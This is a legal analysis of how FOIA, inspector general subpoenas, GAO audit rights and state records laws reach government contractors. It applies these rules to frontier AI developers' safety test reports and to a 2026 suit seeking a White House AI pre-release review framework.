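A company can join an existing lawsuit, as the grocers' association did, or sue to stop an agency from releasing its information, as Hercules did over its telephone directory. As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to file reports on how many women and members of minorities it employed, and in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) it tried to block their release. The Supreme Court held that FOIA gave Chrysler no right to secrecy, because the exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. But Chrysler could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that some other law forbade the release.

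That other law is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the act covers at least everything Exemption 4 does. So an official who wants to release a contractor's confidential test report generally can't, even if the public has a strong interest in it. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to warn companies before releasing material that may be confidential and give them time to object, which is fair to the companies but adds to the delay.

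Companies still lose if their information isn't commercial. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Labor* (2025), a news organization wanted workforce reports that federal contractors had filed with the government. The reports count employees by job category, race, ethnicity and sex. The department released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld those of the thousands that did. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the news organization. It held that the reports were not commercial information, and that they did not become commercial just because a business had compiled them or a rival might learn something from them.

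The D.C. Circuit had taken a similar approach two years earlier, when a watchdog group asked the Bureau of Prisons about the companies that supplied its execution drug. The bureau argued that the suppliers would lose business if they were exposed. The court answered that information isn't commercial just because releasing it would have commercial consequences, and sent the case back.

These rulings should help someone who asks how many safety engineers a contractor employs, but probably not the reporter who wants the test reports. A company's tests of a product it hopes to sell are commercial under almost any definition.

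### Advice from outside the agency

Exemption 5 covers "inter-agency or intra-agency" memorandums and letters that another party couldn't obtain from the agency in a lawsuit. In practice, it lets agencies withhold records protected by the government's legal privileges. Attorney-client privilege protects legal advice, and work-product protection covers papers that lawyers and their helpers prepare for litigation. The presidential communications privilege protects documents that presidents and their close advisers use in making decisions. The deliberative process privilege protects opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, though not usually plain facts. This privilege expires after 25 years.

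The exemption can cover a memo from a private consultant, even though a consultant is not an agency. Since the 1970s courts have developed the consultant corollary, which treats an outside adviser's papers as internal if the adviser does work an employee might have done. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit applied it to comments from outside lawyers whose advice the Pentagon had sought on its rules for military commissions.

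The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether the corollary is valid. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Court assumed it was valid but still ruled unanimously for the requesters. Indian tribes had written to the department about how to divide scarce water, and the department wanted to keep the letters private. The Court held that the tribes were not like consultants because they were arguing for their own share of the water, which would leave less for other users.

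The Ninth Circuit adopted the corollary in *Rojas*, the case of the rejected air traffic controller. The consulting firm had written the three disputed documents at the request of the agency's lawyers, who expected litigation over the hiring test. The majority reasoned that the exemption gives agencies the privileges that other litigants have, and that those privileges commonly cover work by hired experts. It saw no sign that Congress wanted agencies to lose them when their own staff lacked the expertise. It read "intra-agency" broadly enough to include a consultant who acts as an employee would and has no separate interest in the matter.

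The dissenting judges read the statute more literally. FOIA's definition of "agency" leaves out private firms, so a firm's letter to an agency is neither between agencies nor within one. This is the more natural reading of "intra-agency", but the majority's reading makes more practical sense, since it would be odd if a memo lost its protection because an agency had hired its author for three months instead of three years. The three judges who first heard the appeal, in 2019, had also split over this question, and two of them had rejected the corollary.

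The corollary creates a difficulty for requesters who rely on *Burka*. To show that an agency created a document through its contractor, they argue that the contractor was working almost as part of the agency's staff. The agency can reply that this makes the document internal, so Exemption 5 protects it. Requesters can point out that test results are mostly facts, which the deliberative process privilege does not usually cover. They can also point out that a company reporting on its own product has an obvious interest in how the report reads, as the tribes did in their letters. An independent laboratory that the department hired to check the company's work would look much more like a consultant.

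### Whether release would do harm

Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it foresees harm from releasing it or another law forbids the release. This rule matters most for Exemption 5, which agencies used to claim for almost any draft.

The D.C. Circuit enforced the requirement in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), which arose after an FBI agent posed as a journalist during an investigation. The bureau justified withholding some internal drafts by saying in general terms that disclosure would discourage frank discussion. The court held that an agency must explain concretely why releasing the particular kind of material at issue would impede its deliberations, and ordered the release of some of the documents.

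The rule adds little to Exemption 1, where officials must already predict harm to classify anything, or to Exemption 3, where another law forbids the release. For Exemption 4, it may restore part of what requesters lost in *Argus Leader*. The newspaper had made its request in 2011, so the new rule did not apply to that case. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which is close to what Breyer wanted. The requester still lost, because the agency had shown that a drug company's competitors could use the withheld details of its clinical trials. Agencies can also argue that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the release, in which case they would not have to show harm.

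### The White House's AI framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (2026) tests how FOIA's exemptions apply to records about the most advanced AI models. Government offices held the records, so constructive control was not at issue. The lead defendant, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), is part of the Executive Office of the President and coordinates cyber policy. Unlike DOGE, it accepts that FOIA covers it, and in March 2026 it proposed its own FOIA rules in the *Federal Register*.

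President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the executive order gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. A developer would give the government up to 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before anyone else outside the company could use it. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. The order called for a classified process to decide which models were covered but did not describe the framework itself as classified.

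Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two new models, with ninety minutes' notice. The department at first restored one of them only to trusted partners, whose names it did not publish, and lifted the controls on June 30. In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to share information about software weaknesses. On August 3 an unnamed official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it, reportedly saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone."

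On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often litigates over government records, sent requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, and the names of the companies taking part or under consideration. For GOLD EAGLE, it asked for the names of the companies, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies joined. It also asked the agencies to release whatever parts they could and to list anything they withheld in a Vaughn index.

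The group wanted a fast answer because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office told the group to submit its request another way, and the other two agencies did not respond to the request for a fast answer within the ten days the law allows. The group sued on September 1. It asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and the release of the records, with a Vaughn index, by the end of the month. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that a week later more than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework.

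On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request. The group still wanted the framework's text and the legal authority for both programs. It limited its request for GOLD EAGLE's terms to records the government had given to AI companies. It dropped its request for lists of the participating companies and asked instead for documents identifying the trusted partners.

The government answered on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its Vaughn index, which cover all four agencies.

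| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

For Exemption 1, the government wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". For Exemption 3, it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. For Exemption 4, it said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. For Exemption 5, it claimed the presidential communications, deliberative process and attorney-client privileges. It also said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

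The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had refused to release the information despite its September agreement with the group. Such agreements usually settle which records an agency will review and by when, but they don't normally commit it to releasing anything.

### How the government's claims might fare

The government's claim that it may withhold the draft executive order looks strong. A draft that records discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel is both deliberative and close to legal advice, though the government should still have to explain what harm its release would do. Oddly, this is the only record the government cited on the legal authority for either program. Either it found no finished document setting out that authority, or it didn't look in the right place, and the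 group could challenge the search on that basis. The index also lists no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Exemption 5 fits the framework itself much less well. The White House had announced that the framework was complete, and under *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) an agency cannot use the deliberative process privilege to withhold the rules it actually follows. The presidential communications privilege can cover finished documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among agencies, partly because the government was treating it as binding policy while keeping it secret.

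Protect Democracy also alleges that officials shared the framework with selected AI companies. If they did, it is hard to call the document internal. The consultant corollary shouldn't help the government, because a company negotiating the rules for its own products is pursuing its own interests, much as the tribes in *Klamath* were.

It is also doubtful that Exemption 3 applies. The 2015 act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as a description of a security flaw. If the framework was shared at all, it went from the government to a company, and a procedure for reviewing AI models isn't clearly a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. The act was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it, but an expiry would probably not help the group. The listed records all predate September 30, and the act continues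 to protect information that companies shared while it was in force.

The claim that the trusted partners' names are confidential business information is more plausible. Companies often keep their customer lists private, and the labs may well have been promised secrecy. But the government wrote the messages to tell the labs which customers it had cleared. Exemption 4 can protect a lab's customer list, because that is information obtained from a company, but it doesn't protect the government's decision about which customers to approve. A judge might find the two impossible to separate, since releasing the approved names would also reveal some of the customers.

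The remaining exemption, Exemption 1, is the government's best chance of keeping the framework and the names secret. The official's remark in August strongly implied that the framework was unclassified. If officials classified it after the request arrived on August 7, a senior official had to take part in or direct the classification. The judge can ask who classified it, when, and at what level. The government's wording doesn't establish the level, because the executive order uses "serious damage" for secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information.

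The judge could also read all 60 pages privately in an afternoon. But judges rarely overrule officials on national security, and the government will probably withhold most of the material if it can show that it followed the classification rules. The group's most likely gain is a partial release, such as the passages on how a company joins the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on November 6.

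Reporters had learned one of the framework's main limits without FOIA. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described it in August, after a White House meeting with technology companies. The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that ONCD has received confidential lists of AI labs' customers. It also shows that by June 25, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, the government was telling labs which trusted partners it had cleared.

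## What inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office may see

Government auditors can read many contractor files that the public cannot get, but much of what they read is not shared beyond Congress. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Government Contractor Audit Findings* requires inspectors general to report to Congress twice a year on significant findings from completed contract audits, such as more than $10 million in questioned costs. The public version can omit anything covered by a FOIA exemption, but several congressional committees get the full text within seven days.

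The U.S. Code's *Information on websites of Offices of Inspectors General* requires an inspector general to post each finished audit, inspection or evaluation online within three days of sending it to the head of the agency, except for anything the law forbids disclosing. So a reporter who can't get a company's test reports may be able to read what an auditor concluded from them, if the auditor got them.

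An inspector general can usually get a contractor's records even if the contract has no audit clause. GAO can demand them only where a law or an agreement already gives it access.

### What an inspector general can demand

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives inspectors general two ways to get documents. The first is a right to see every record "available to" their own agency that relates to its programs. Since 2016 this right has overridden other laws, except those that expressly mention the inspector general and limit access. An official therefore can't withhold a company's test report just because it contains trade secrets. Inspectors general also need the attorney general's approval to see grand jury material.

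The word "available" makes this right much broader than the public's. In *Forsham*, the public could not get the researchers' data because the diabetes institute had a right to it but had never used that right. An inspector general has a strong argument that records are "available" to an agency if the agency can get them by asking. At the Energy Department's laboratories, that argument would cover even contractor-owned records, since the department can inspect those too.

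The other way to get records is a subpoena, a legal order to hand them over. An inspector general can send one to anyone except a federal agency. It can cover data in any medium and physical objects, as long as the inspector general needs them for the job. If a company refuses, the inspector general has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

Section 406 lets inspectors general take sworn statements, but it doesn't let them force anyone to give one. This limits audits of technical work, because engineers often know about failures that nobody wrote down. The Defense Department's inspector general can subpoena witnesses after giving the attorney general seven days' notice, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*. So an engineer at a Defense Department contractor might have to testify about a failed test, while an engineer doing the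 same work for the Energy Department could decline.

### The Westinghouse audits

The leading case on these subpoenas is *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1986), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. It concerned Westinghouse's internal audit reports.

In 1983 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the Defense Contract Audit Agency, a separate office that checks what contractors charge, and found that contractors at six of the 23 sites where the agency had offices would not show it their internal audits. Four contractors then agreed to allow some access, but Westinghouse and one other company still refused. Westinghouse said its contract gave the agency no right to the reports. In September 1984 the inspector general subpoenaed every internal audit whose cost Westinghouse had charged to defense work, and he asked the agency's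 auditors to investigate for him.

Westinghouse argued that the inspector general was simply lending his subpoena power to an office that had none. A Senate committee's statement from 1978, when Congress created most of the inspectors general, was good evidence for Westinghouse. The committee wrote that using the subpoena power to get information for another part of an agency "would clearly be improper."

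Judge Arlin Adams answered that the committee was considering a different arrangement. The 1978 law moved all of a department's auditing to its inspector general, so the other parts of the department did no auditing. When Congress created the Defense Department's inspector general in 1982, it left several audit offices in place and let the inspector general use their staff, so it must have expected those staff to see the documents he subpoenaed.

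Westinghouse also argued that the inspector general had approved the agency's request without thinking about it. He testified that the company's flat refusal had made him suspicious. He wanted to know whether people inside Westinghouse could manipulate the accounting records behind its prices, and whether the company fought waste as hard on government work as on commercial work, where it had to absorb extra costs itself. The trial judge found him completely credible, and the Third Circuit saw no reason to disagree.

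The Third Circuit said a court will enforce a subpoena if the law authorizes it, the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry, and the demand is not unreasonably broad or burdensome. A company can also resist a subpoena issued for an improper purpose, such as harassment. Westinghouse pointed out that the statute covers only "necessary" information, but the court found no sign that Congress meant the word to narrow the subpoena power.

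Other judges have read auditors' powers just as broadly. In *United States v. Aero Mayflower Transit Co.* (D.D.C. 1986), a case about Defense Department subpoenas to moving companies, the federal trial court in Washington said it had to enforce an inspector general's subpoena unless the material was "plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of the agency.

In *Westinghouse*, the company and the audit agency were still arguing before another tribunal about what the contract allowed. The Third Circuit declined to decide that dispute and said it had no bearing on the inspector general's subpoena. This may be the most important part of the case for a company that wants to keep its files private, because it means the company can't defeat such a subpoena by pointing out that it never agreed to an audit. The audit agency later got its own, narrower subpoena power, but in 1988 another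 appeals court held that this power did not cover a shipbuilder's internal audits. An inspector general could therefore obtain the kind of report that the audit agency could not.

### Where the power runs out

Courts can still refuse to enforce an inspector general's subpoena that exceeds the office's authority. In *Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General* (1993), the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which runs a pension system for railroad workers, had subpoenaed a railroad's records. The trial judge found that the real purpose was to check whether the railroad was complying with the rules, and refused to enforce the subpoena. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal because checking compliance was the job of the agencies that enforced the rules, and the inspector general's role was to audit those agencies' work. The Fifth Circuit later enforced a different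 inspector general's subpoena, which was issued to test how efficiently the government was running a program.

The difference between these two cases is small. The Energy Department's inspector general could demand a company's safety tests to find out whether officials were supervising the company properly. If the inspector general checked every test against the safety rules because officials weren't doing it, the company could cite *Burlington Northern*. But auditing officials who fail to check the tests will usually require reading the tests, so a careful inspector general should have little trouble keeping the audit lawful.

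In November 2014, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that Sandia Corporation had used federal money to plan a campaign to get its laboratory contract extended without competition. The campaign targeted members of Congress and federal officials, and people at Sandia's parent company, Lockheed Martin, took part. In 2015 Sandia paid almost $4.8 million to settle the government's claims. A reporter would have had trouble uncovering the campaign with a FOIA request, because a laboratory contractor normally owns its correspondence with its parent company.

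The other investigation concerned Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State where contractors are building a plant to treat radioactive waste. One of them, URS, had fired Donna Busche, a safety manager who had raised concerns about the plant. The inspector general examined whether the firing was retaliation. URS and Bechtel, the lead contractor, withheld thousands of documents, claiming they were confidential communications with lawyers or legal work. In October 2014 the inspector general reported that it could not reach a conclusion without those documents.

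It is uncertain whether the contractors could do the same today. The inspector general could argue that if a contract lets the department inspect every record, privileged records are "available to" the department, and the 2016 law therefore overrides the privilege. The contractors would reply that if Congress had meant to set aside a privilege as old and important as attorney-client privilege, it would have said so. They would have a stronger case against a subpoena, because the law's override applies only to the inspector general's right to see records available to the department. A company that expects trouble therefore has a reason to let its lawyers run any sensitive investigation.

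### When a department head can step in

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General*, the head of an agency and the next official in rank normally may not prevent the agency's inspector general from starting or finishing an audit, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

Congress has made exceptions for sensitive subjects. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) listed six agencies whose heads had the power under the Inspector General Act to stop an audit: the Departments of Defense, the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security, plus the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve Board. The director of the CIA had a similar power under a separate law.

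The Defense Department's version covers operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The defense secretary can stop an audit that needs such information, block a subpoena, or keep the inspector general from seeing the information if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has 30 days to send Congress the reasons. The Treasury secretary can also stop audits, subpoenas, and access to protected information, according to the text on govinfo.

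The Energy secretary was not on GAO's list, but Congress gave the secretary a narrower power in 2016. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can keep the inspector general from seeing Restricted Data, certain information about nuclear security, and intelligence or counterintelligence. The secretary must first find that this is necessary to protect national security or prevent serious harm to it. The secretary must give the inspector general the reasons in writing within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to send Congress a statement.

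Unlike the Defense Department's law, this one doesn't mention stopping an audit or a subpoena. An Energy Department audit could therefore go ahead without the forbidden documents, and the inspector general could report what was missing. That is some protection, since an audit with an obvious gap may attract more attention than one that never began. But it wouldn't help much if the missing documents covered the audit's whole subject. If an AI model's most dangerous test results contained nuclear weapons data, the secretary could put them off limits, and the inspector general could end up auditing only the budget for those tests.

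### What GAO can get from agencies

GAO can investigate almost any federal program. Under section 717 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, must evaluate a program when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with authority over the program asks. The Comptroller General can also start an evaluation without being asked.

GAO obtains documents under section 716 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, which lets the Comptroller General get any agency records the job requires and sue for them if necessary. Congress made the right to sue explicit in a 2017 amendment.

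GAO must take several steps before it can sue an agency for a record. If the agency doesn't produce the record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send the agency's head a formal request, which the head has 20 days to answer. If the agency still doesn't produce the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president, Congress and several senior officials, and can sue in Washington 20 days after that. This is much faster than most FOIA lawsuits, but GAO has a reason not to sue agencies, because it will need their help for the next audit.

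A FOIA exemption alone doesn't entitle an agency to withhold a record from GAO. Suppose the Energy Department cites Exemption 5 and refuses to hand over its internal discussion of a company's failed tests. If the exemption applied, the department could withhold the record from a reporter. But to keep GAO from suing, the president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget would have to certify that the record qualifies for that exemption, or for the one on law enforcement records, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the government's operations. The official would also have to explain why, and could not delegate the decision.

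GAO can't sue or issue a subpoena for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. It may still ask for these records, but if the agency refuses, GAO can't force it to comply.

A separate rule, the U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers*, covers spending that agencies account for only with a certificate from the president or another official, without the usual receipts. It lets GAO check whether the law authorized the payment and whether the agency actually made it, which is a much narrower question than whether the money was well spent.

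### What GAO can get from companies

Under the U.S. Code, GAO can subpoena a company only for records to which it already has access "by law or by agreement." That right of access normally comes from a clause in the contract. An inspector general doesn't need a separate right of access and can rely on the subpoena power itself.

Two statutes require that clause in many contracts, 10 U.S.C. 3841 for the military and 41 U.S.C. 4706 for civilian agencies. They generally apply to contracts that the government awards without sealed bids and that exceed the threshold for small purchases. The clause lets GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract until three years after the final payment. GAO can also interview the contractor's current employees about transactions under the contract. The contractor doesn't have to create records that it wouldn't otherwise keep.

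The words "directly pertain" come from a 1951 disagreement in Congress. Representative Porter Hardy wanted GAO to have access to all "pertinent" records. Representative Clare Hoffman worried that GAO would go on "unnecessary snooping expeditions" and proposed adding the word "directly." Hardy didn't object, and the House accepted the change without debate.

That word decided much of the Supreme Court case *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983). In 1973 Merck signed three contracts with the Defense Department and one with the Veterans' Administration to sell them standard drugs at fixed prices based on its catalog or on competition. Nobody in the government asked at the time what the drugs cost to make. In August 1974 GAO demanded Merck's cost records.

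GAO's interest went beyond four contracts. Senator Gaylord Nelson and his staff had been pressing it to use its access to drug companies' records to inform the public about the companies' profits. GAO began studying the industry, and six companies, including Merck, cooperated with the first stage. When GAO planned to collect more sensitive figures, Merck wanted assurances of confidentiality. GAO at first agreed to keep the companies anonymous, but senators wanted the data published. GAO then sent formal demands to all six companies.

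The Court let GAO see Merck's records of the drugs' direct costs, such as materials, labor, quality control, factory operations and delivery. GAO could not see records of what Merck spent on research and development, marketing, distribution or administration, unless those amounts were already part of the direct costs.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, reasoned that Congress wanted GAO to find fraud and waste but also wanted to protect companies from broad intrusion into their private business, and that these aims conflicted. Direct costs affect what the government pays, so GAO needs them to judge whether the government got a fair deal. Research and marketing costs may also affect a catalog price, but they reveal a lot about business unrelated to the government. If GAO could see every cost that Merck paid from funds that included federal payments, almost nothing in the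 company's books would be private.

Four justices disagreed with part of this. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, would have let GAO see the indirect costs as well. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have barred GAO from seeing even the direct costs. Blackmun objected that the majority had looked only briefly at the words of the statute before turning to its purposes.

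O'Connor's compromise is sensible for a company that sells the same pills to everyone, but it left GAO with little to examine. The government's lawyer told the justices that GAO would see records of only about nine percent of Merck's costs. That estimate came from a professor, and according to the Supreme Court's transcript, when a justice asked how he had reached it, the lawyer said he didn't know. Even if the number was wrong, the lawyer was right that a drug company's largest costs may have little to do with making the pills.

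Developing a leading AI model likewise costs far more than answering one more question with it. If an agency bought access to a model at the price everyone else pays, GAO could probably see what it cost the company to serve the agency, but *Merck* would limit its access to records of what the company spent on training or safety research. If a contract instead paid the company to develop a model, the government would be buying the research, and the cost of that research would directly pertain to the contract.

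The case was about costs, so it doesn't settle whether GAO could read a company's test reports, but the same wording should apply. GAO could almost certainly see tests that the contract required, but it would have a much harder time getting tests that the company ran for its own purposes a year before the government became a customer.

The Court did, however, reject Merck's argument that the demand was improper because its real purpose was to study the industry or satisfy individual senators. It held that GAO could use its access to judge the prices and look for waste, whatever else had prompted the demand. All the justices who wrote or joined an opinion on the limits of the clause were interpreting a statute, and Merck accepted that Congress could require contractors to open all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. A future law could therefore give GAO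 the access it lost in 1983.

### Commercial purchases and other transactions

A company can reduce what auditors see by selling the government a commercial product. Under the purchasing rules in force when the current overhaul began in 2025, the clause that lets an agency's own auditors examine a company's costs generally did not apply to such a sale. A shorter clause still let GAO examine the main contractor's directly pertinent records, but normally not those of subcontractors that supplied commercial products. Agencies have since been adopting new versions of the rules, so a contract's own clauses are a better guide than the old standard text.

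The lighter rules make sense when thousands of businesses buy the same software, because competition should keep the price reasonable without an audit. That argument is weaker for an advanced AI system that only two or three companies can build, or one that a company has changed substantially for the government. Even if competition does keep the price reasonable, it doesn't show whether the company told the truth about its safety tests.

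GAO can have even less access to records under other transactions, because the two audit statutes apply only to procurement contracts. For prototypes that the Department of War buys through other transactions, 10 U.S.C. 4022(c) provides some access. As the law stood in 2025, an agreement worth more than $5 million had to let GAO examine the records of the company and others taking part in the work until three years after the final payment.

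The requirement had large exceptions, and it did not apply at all to a company that had made no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year. If a company's only federal agreements that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO could see only the kinds of records that those agreements had already made available for audit. The head of the contracting office could also waive the requirement in the public interest, after notifying Congress and GAO.

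Congress wanted to attract technology companies that had never worked for the Pentagon and might be put off by federal auditors. That was reasonable when the typical newcomer was a small business, but it is harder to defend for a large AI company new to government work, which may be doing some of the most important research in the country.

An inspector general's authority doesn't depend on any of these clauses. Section 406 covers an agency's programs and operations without distinguishing between contracts and other transactions, and *Westinghouse* treated the subpoena as separate from the contract. A company that negotiated an exemption from GAO audits could therefore still get a subpoena from the department's inspector general. *Burlington Northern* shows that the inspector general's audit would have to be about the department's program. At the Department of War, the secretary could also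 stop the audit on national security grounds.

### How the findings get out

The twice-yearly contract findings can help a reporter even when most of the details are missing. For each significant audit, the inspector general must briefly describe the problem and state the amount of money in dispute. The inspector general must also note each redaction. The reporter can then ask for the audit itself. Because a government auditor wrote it and an agency holds it, there should be little argument about whether it is an agency record.

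The chair or ranking member of several congressional committees can request a complete copy of one of these audits, and the agency must provide it within 14 days. The ranking member is the committee's senior member from the minority party, so the president's party can't block the request just by controlling Congress. For the Energy and Defense Departments, the armed services committees have this right too. The agency must mark the passages that are exempt from public release, and rules on classified information still apply.

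An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem reports it immediately to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, updated in August 2026. An inspector general must also post any recommendation for corrective action within three days of sending the agency the final version, but under the law's text on govinfo, this doesn't permit the release of anything another law protects.

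The rules on posting inspector general reports cover audits, inspections and evaluations, but they don't mention investigations of individual people or companies. The inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence agencies as a group have no explicit duty to post any of their reports.

GAO can send an agency a draft report for comment, normally for no more than 30 days. If the agency's comments lead GAO to significantly change a finding or recommendation, GAO must disclose the change in the final report and explain the reason for it. Inspectors general don't have to do this. A careful reader can sometimes tell from these disclosures which criticism an agency disputed most strongly.

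An inspector general's office is part of an executive agency, so FOIA applies to its files, including the documents behind its reports. If the office subpoenas a company's test logs and relies on them in an audit, a reporter can argue that the logs have become agency records. The reporter doesn't need to rely on *Burka*, because the office has its own copies. The company can still claim that the logs are confidential business information, and the office can withhold them under Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement records, if releasing them would interfere with an investigation. But a request made after the investigation has closed may succeed where a request to the department that hired the company would have failed.

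The reporter couldn't use FOIA to get the same logs from GAO, because GAO is part of the legislative branch. GAO has its own rules for public requests, which resemble FOIA in many ways but don't give requesters the right to sue under FOIA. GAO must also keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency would have to, and its staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff for leaking them. GAO can't use this duty to withhold information from Congress.

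### The auditors in 2025 and 2026

These powers matter only if someone is willing and able to use them. Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires. When asked about the removals, he said some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or weren't doing their jobs.

Several of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025, a federal judge agreed that the removals were improper but declined to reinstate them at that stage. The judge reasoned that the president could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. This is probably realistic, but a president who ignores the notice rule may therefore lose very little. Congress had strengthened the rule in 2022 so that it would have time to ask questions before an inspector general left.

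Vacancies have remained high in both years, partly because the White House and the Senate have been slow to nominate and confirm replacements. Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers as confirmed ones, and many are career auditors who take their independence seriously. Critics worry that an acting inspector general who wants the permanent job has a reason not to upset the people who could offer it. An audit that required a fight with a powerful contractor and the officials who hired it would test that worry well.

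The offices also have fewer people. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, which found that some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of fiscal year 2026. The Service also cites accounts that some offices now have political appointees in management jobs, a marked break with past practice.

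Even finished reports were hard to find for a while in 2025. That September, the Office of Management and Budget withheld money from the council that coordinates the inspectors general and runs oversight.gov, the website that collects their reports. Oversight.gov and the websites of several inspectors general went offline, along with pages for reporting fraud. The money didn't arrive until November.

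GAO is better protected from the president, who can't fire the Comptroller General. Only Congress can do that, by impeachment or joint resolution. But GAO depends on Congress for its budget, and in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it by almost half. Congress rejected the cut that November and kept the budget at about $812 million. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended the next month, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head.

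GAO has used its powers to examine how the government uses AI. In July 2025 it reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO got these figures from lists the agencies had compiled, so it didn't need access to the files of the companies that built the systems.

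## How other access laws reach contractors

FOIA's approach to contractors is one of several. Some American states treat certain contractors as public bodies. The United Kingdom and Australia mostly put the duty on the government body, which must get the documents from the contractor. The FAA did not have to do that in *Rojas*. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed wider access to records in one industry, private prisons.

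### Private bodies that do the government's work

In late 1999 *The Commercial Appeal*, a Memphis newspaper, took an interest in Cherokee Children & Family Services, a nonprofit that helped Tennessee run its subsidized day care program. Cherokee screened poor families, helped them find approved day care centers and monitored the placements, but didn't look after children itself. The newspaper asked for its leases, canceled checks, travel expenses and records of what it paid its officers and directors. Cherokee refused. It also cut off the state's auditors soon after they began examining its bank records.

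The newspaper and the state comptroller both sued, and in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Cherokee Children & Family Services, Inc.* (2002), the Tennessee Supreme Court ruled for both. The state's Public Records Act opened "all state, county and municipal records" to any citizen of Tennessee but gave little guidance on whose records those were. Lower courts had asked whether the legislature had set up an organization as a public body, or whether the organization was legally the government's agent. Cherokee was a private corporation, and its contracts stated that it was not anyone's agent.

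The Supreme Court considered agency law a poor guide to privatization because companies that take over public services often work as independent contractors. It held instead that the act covers any private body that is the "functional equivalent" of a government agency. Judges look at all the circumstances, above all how far the body performs a public function. They also consider how much of its money comes from the government, how closely the government regulates or controls it, and whether the legislature created it or a law has already opened its records.

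Cherokee did work that the state had previously done itself, and more than 99% of its money came from government sources. The state didn't fully control Cherokee, but it approved some costs in advance and could audit the work. All of Cherokee's records became public. Cherokee would probably have kept them private under FOIA, because the federal test depends on who supervises the daily work, and Cherokee's own managers did.

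The test also applies to large companies. In April 2007 Alex Friedmann, an editor at Prison Legal News, asked Corrections Corporation of America, the country's largest private prison company, for records about successful lawsuits, and the company refused. The trial judge found that running a prison is "exclusively and traditionally a governmental activity". In *Friedmann v. Corrections Corporation of America* (2009), the Tennessee Court of Appeals quoted that finding and agreed that the company was the functional equivalent of an agency.

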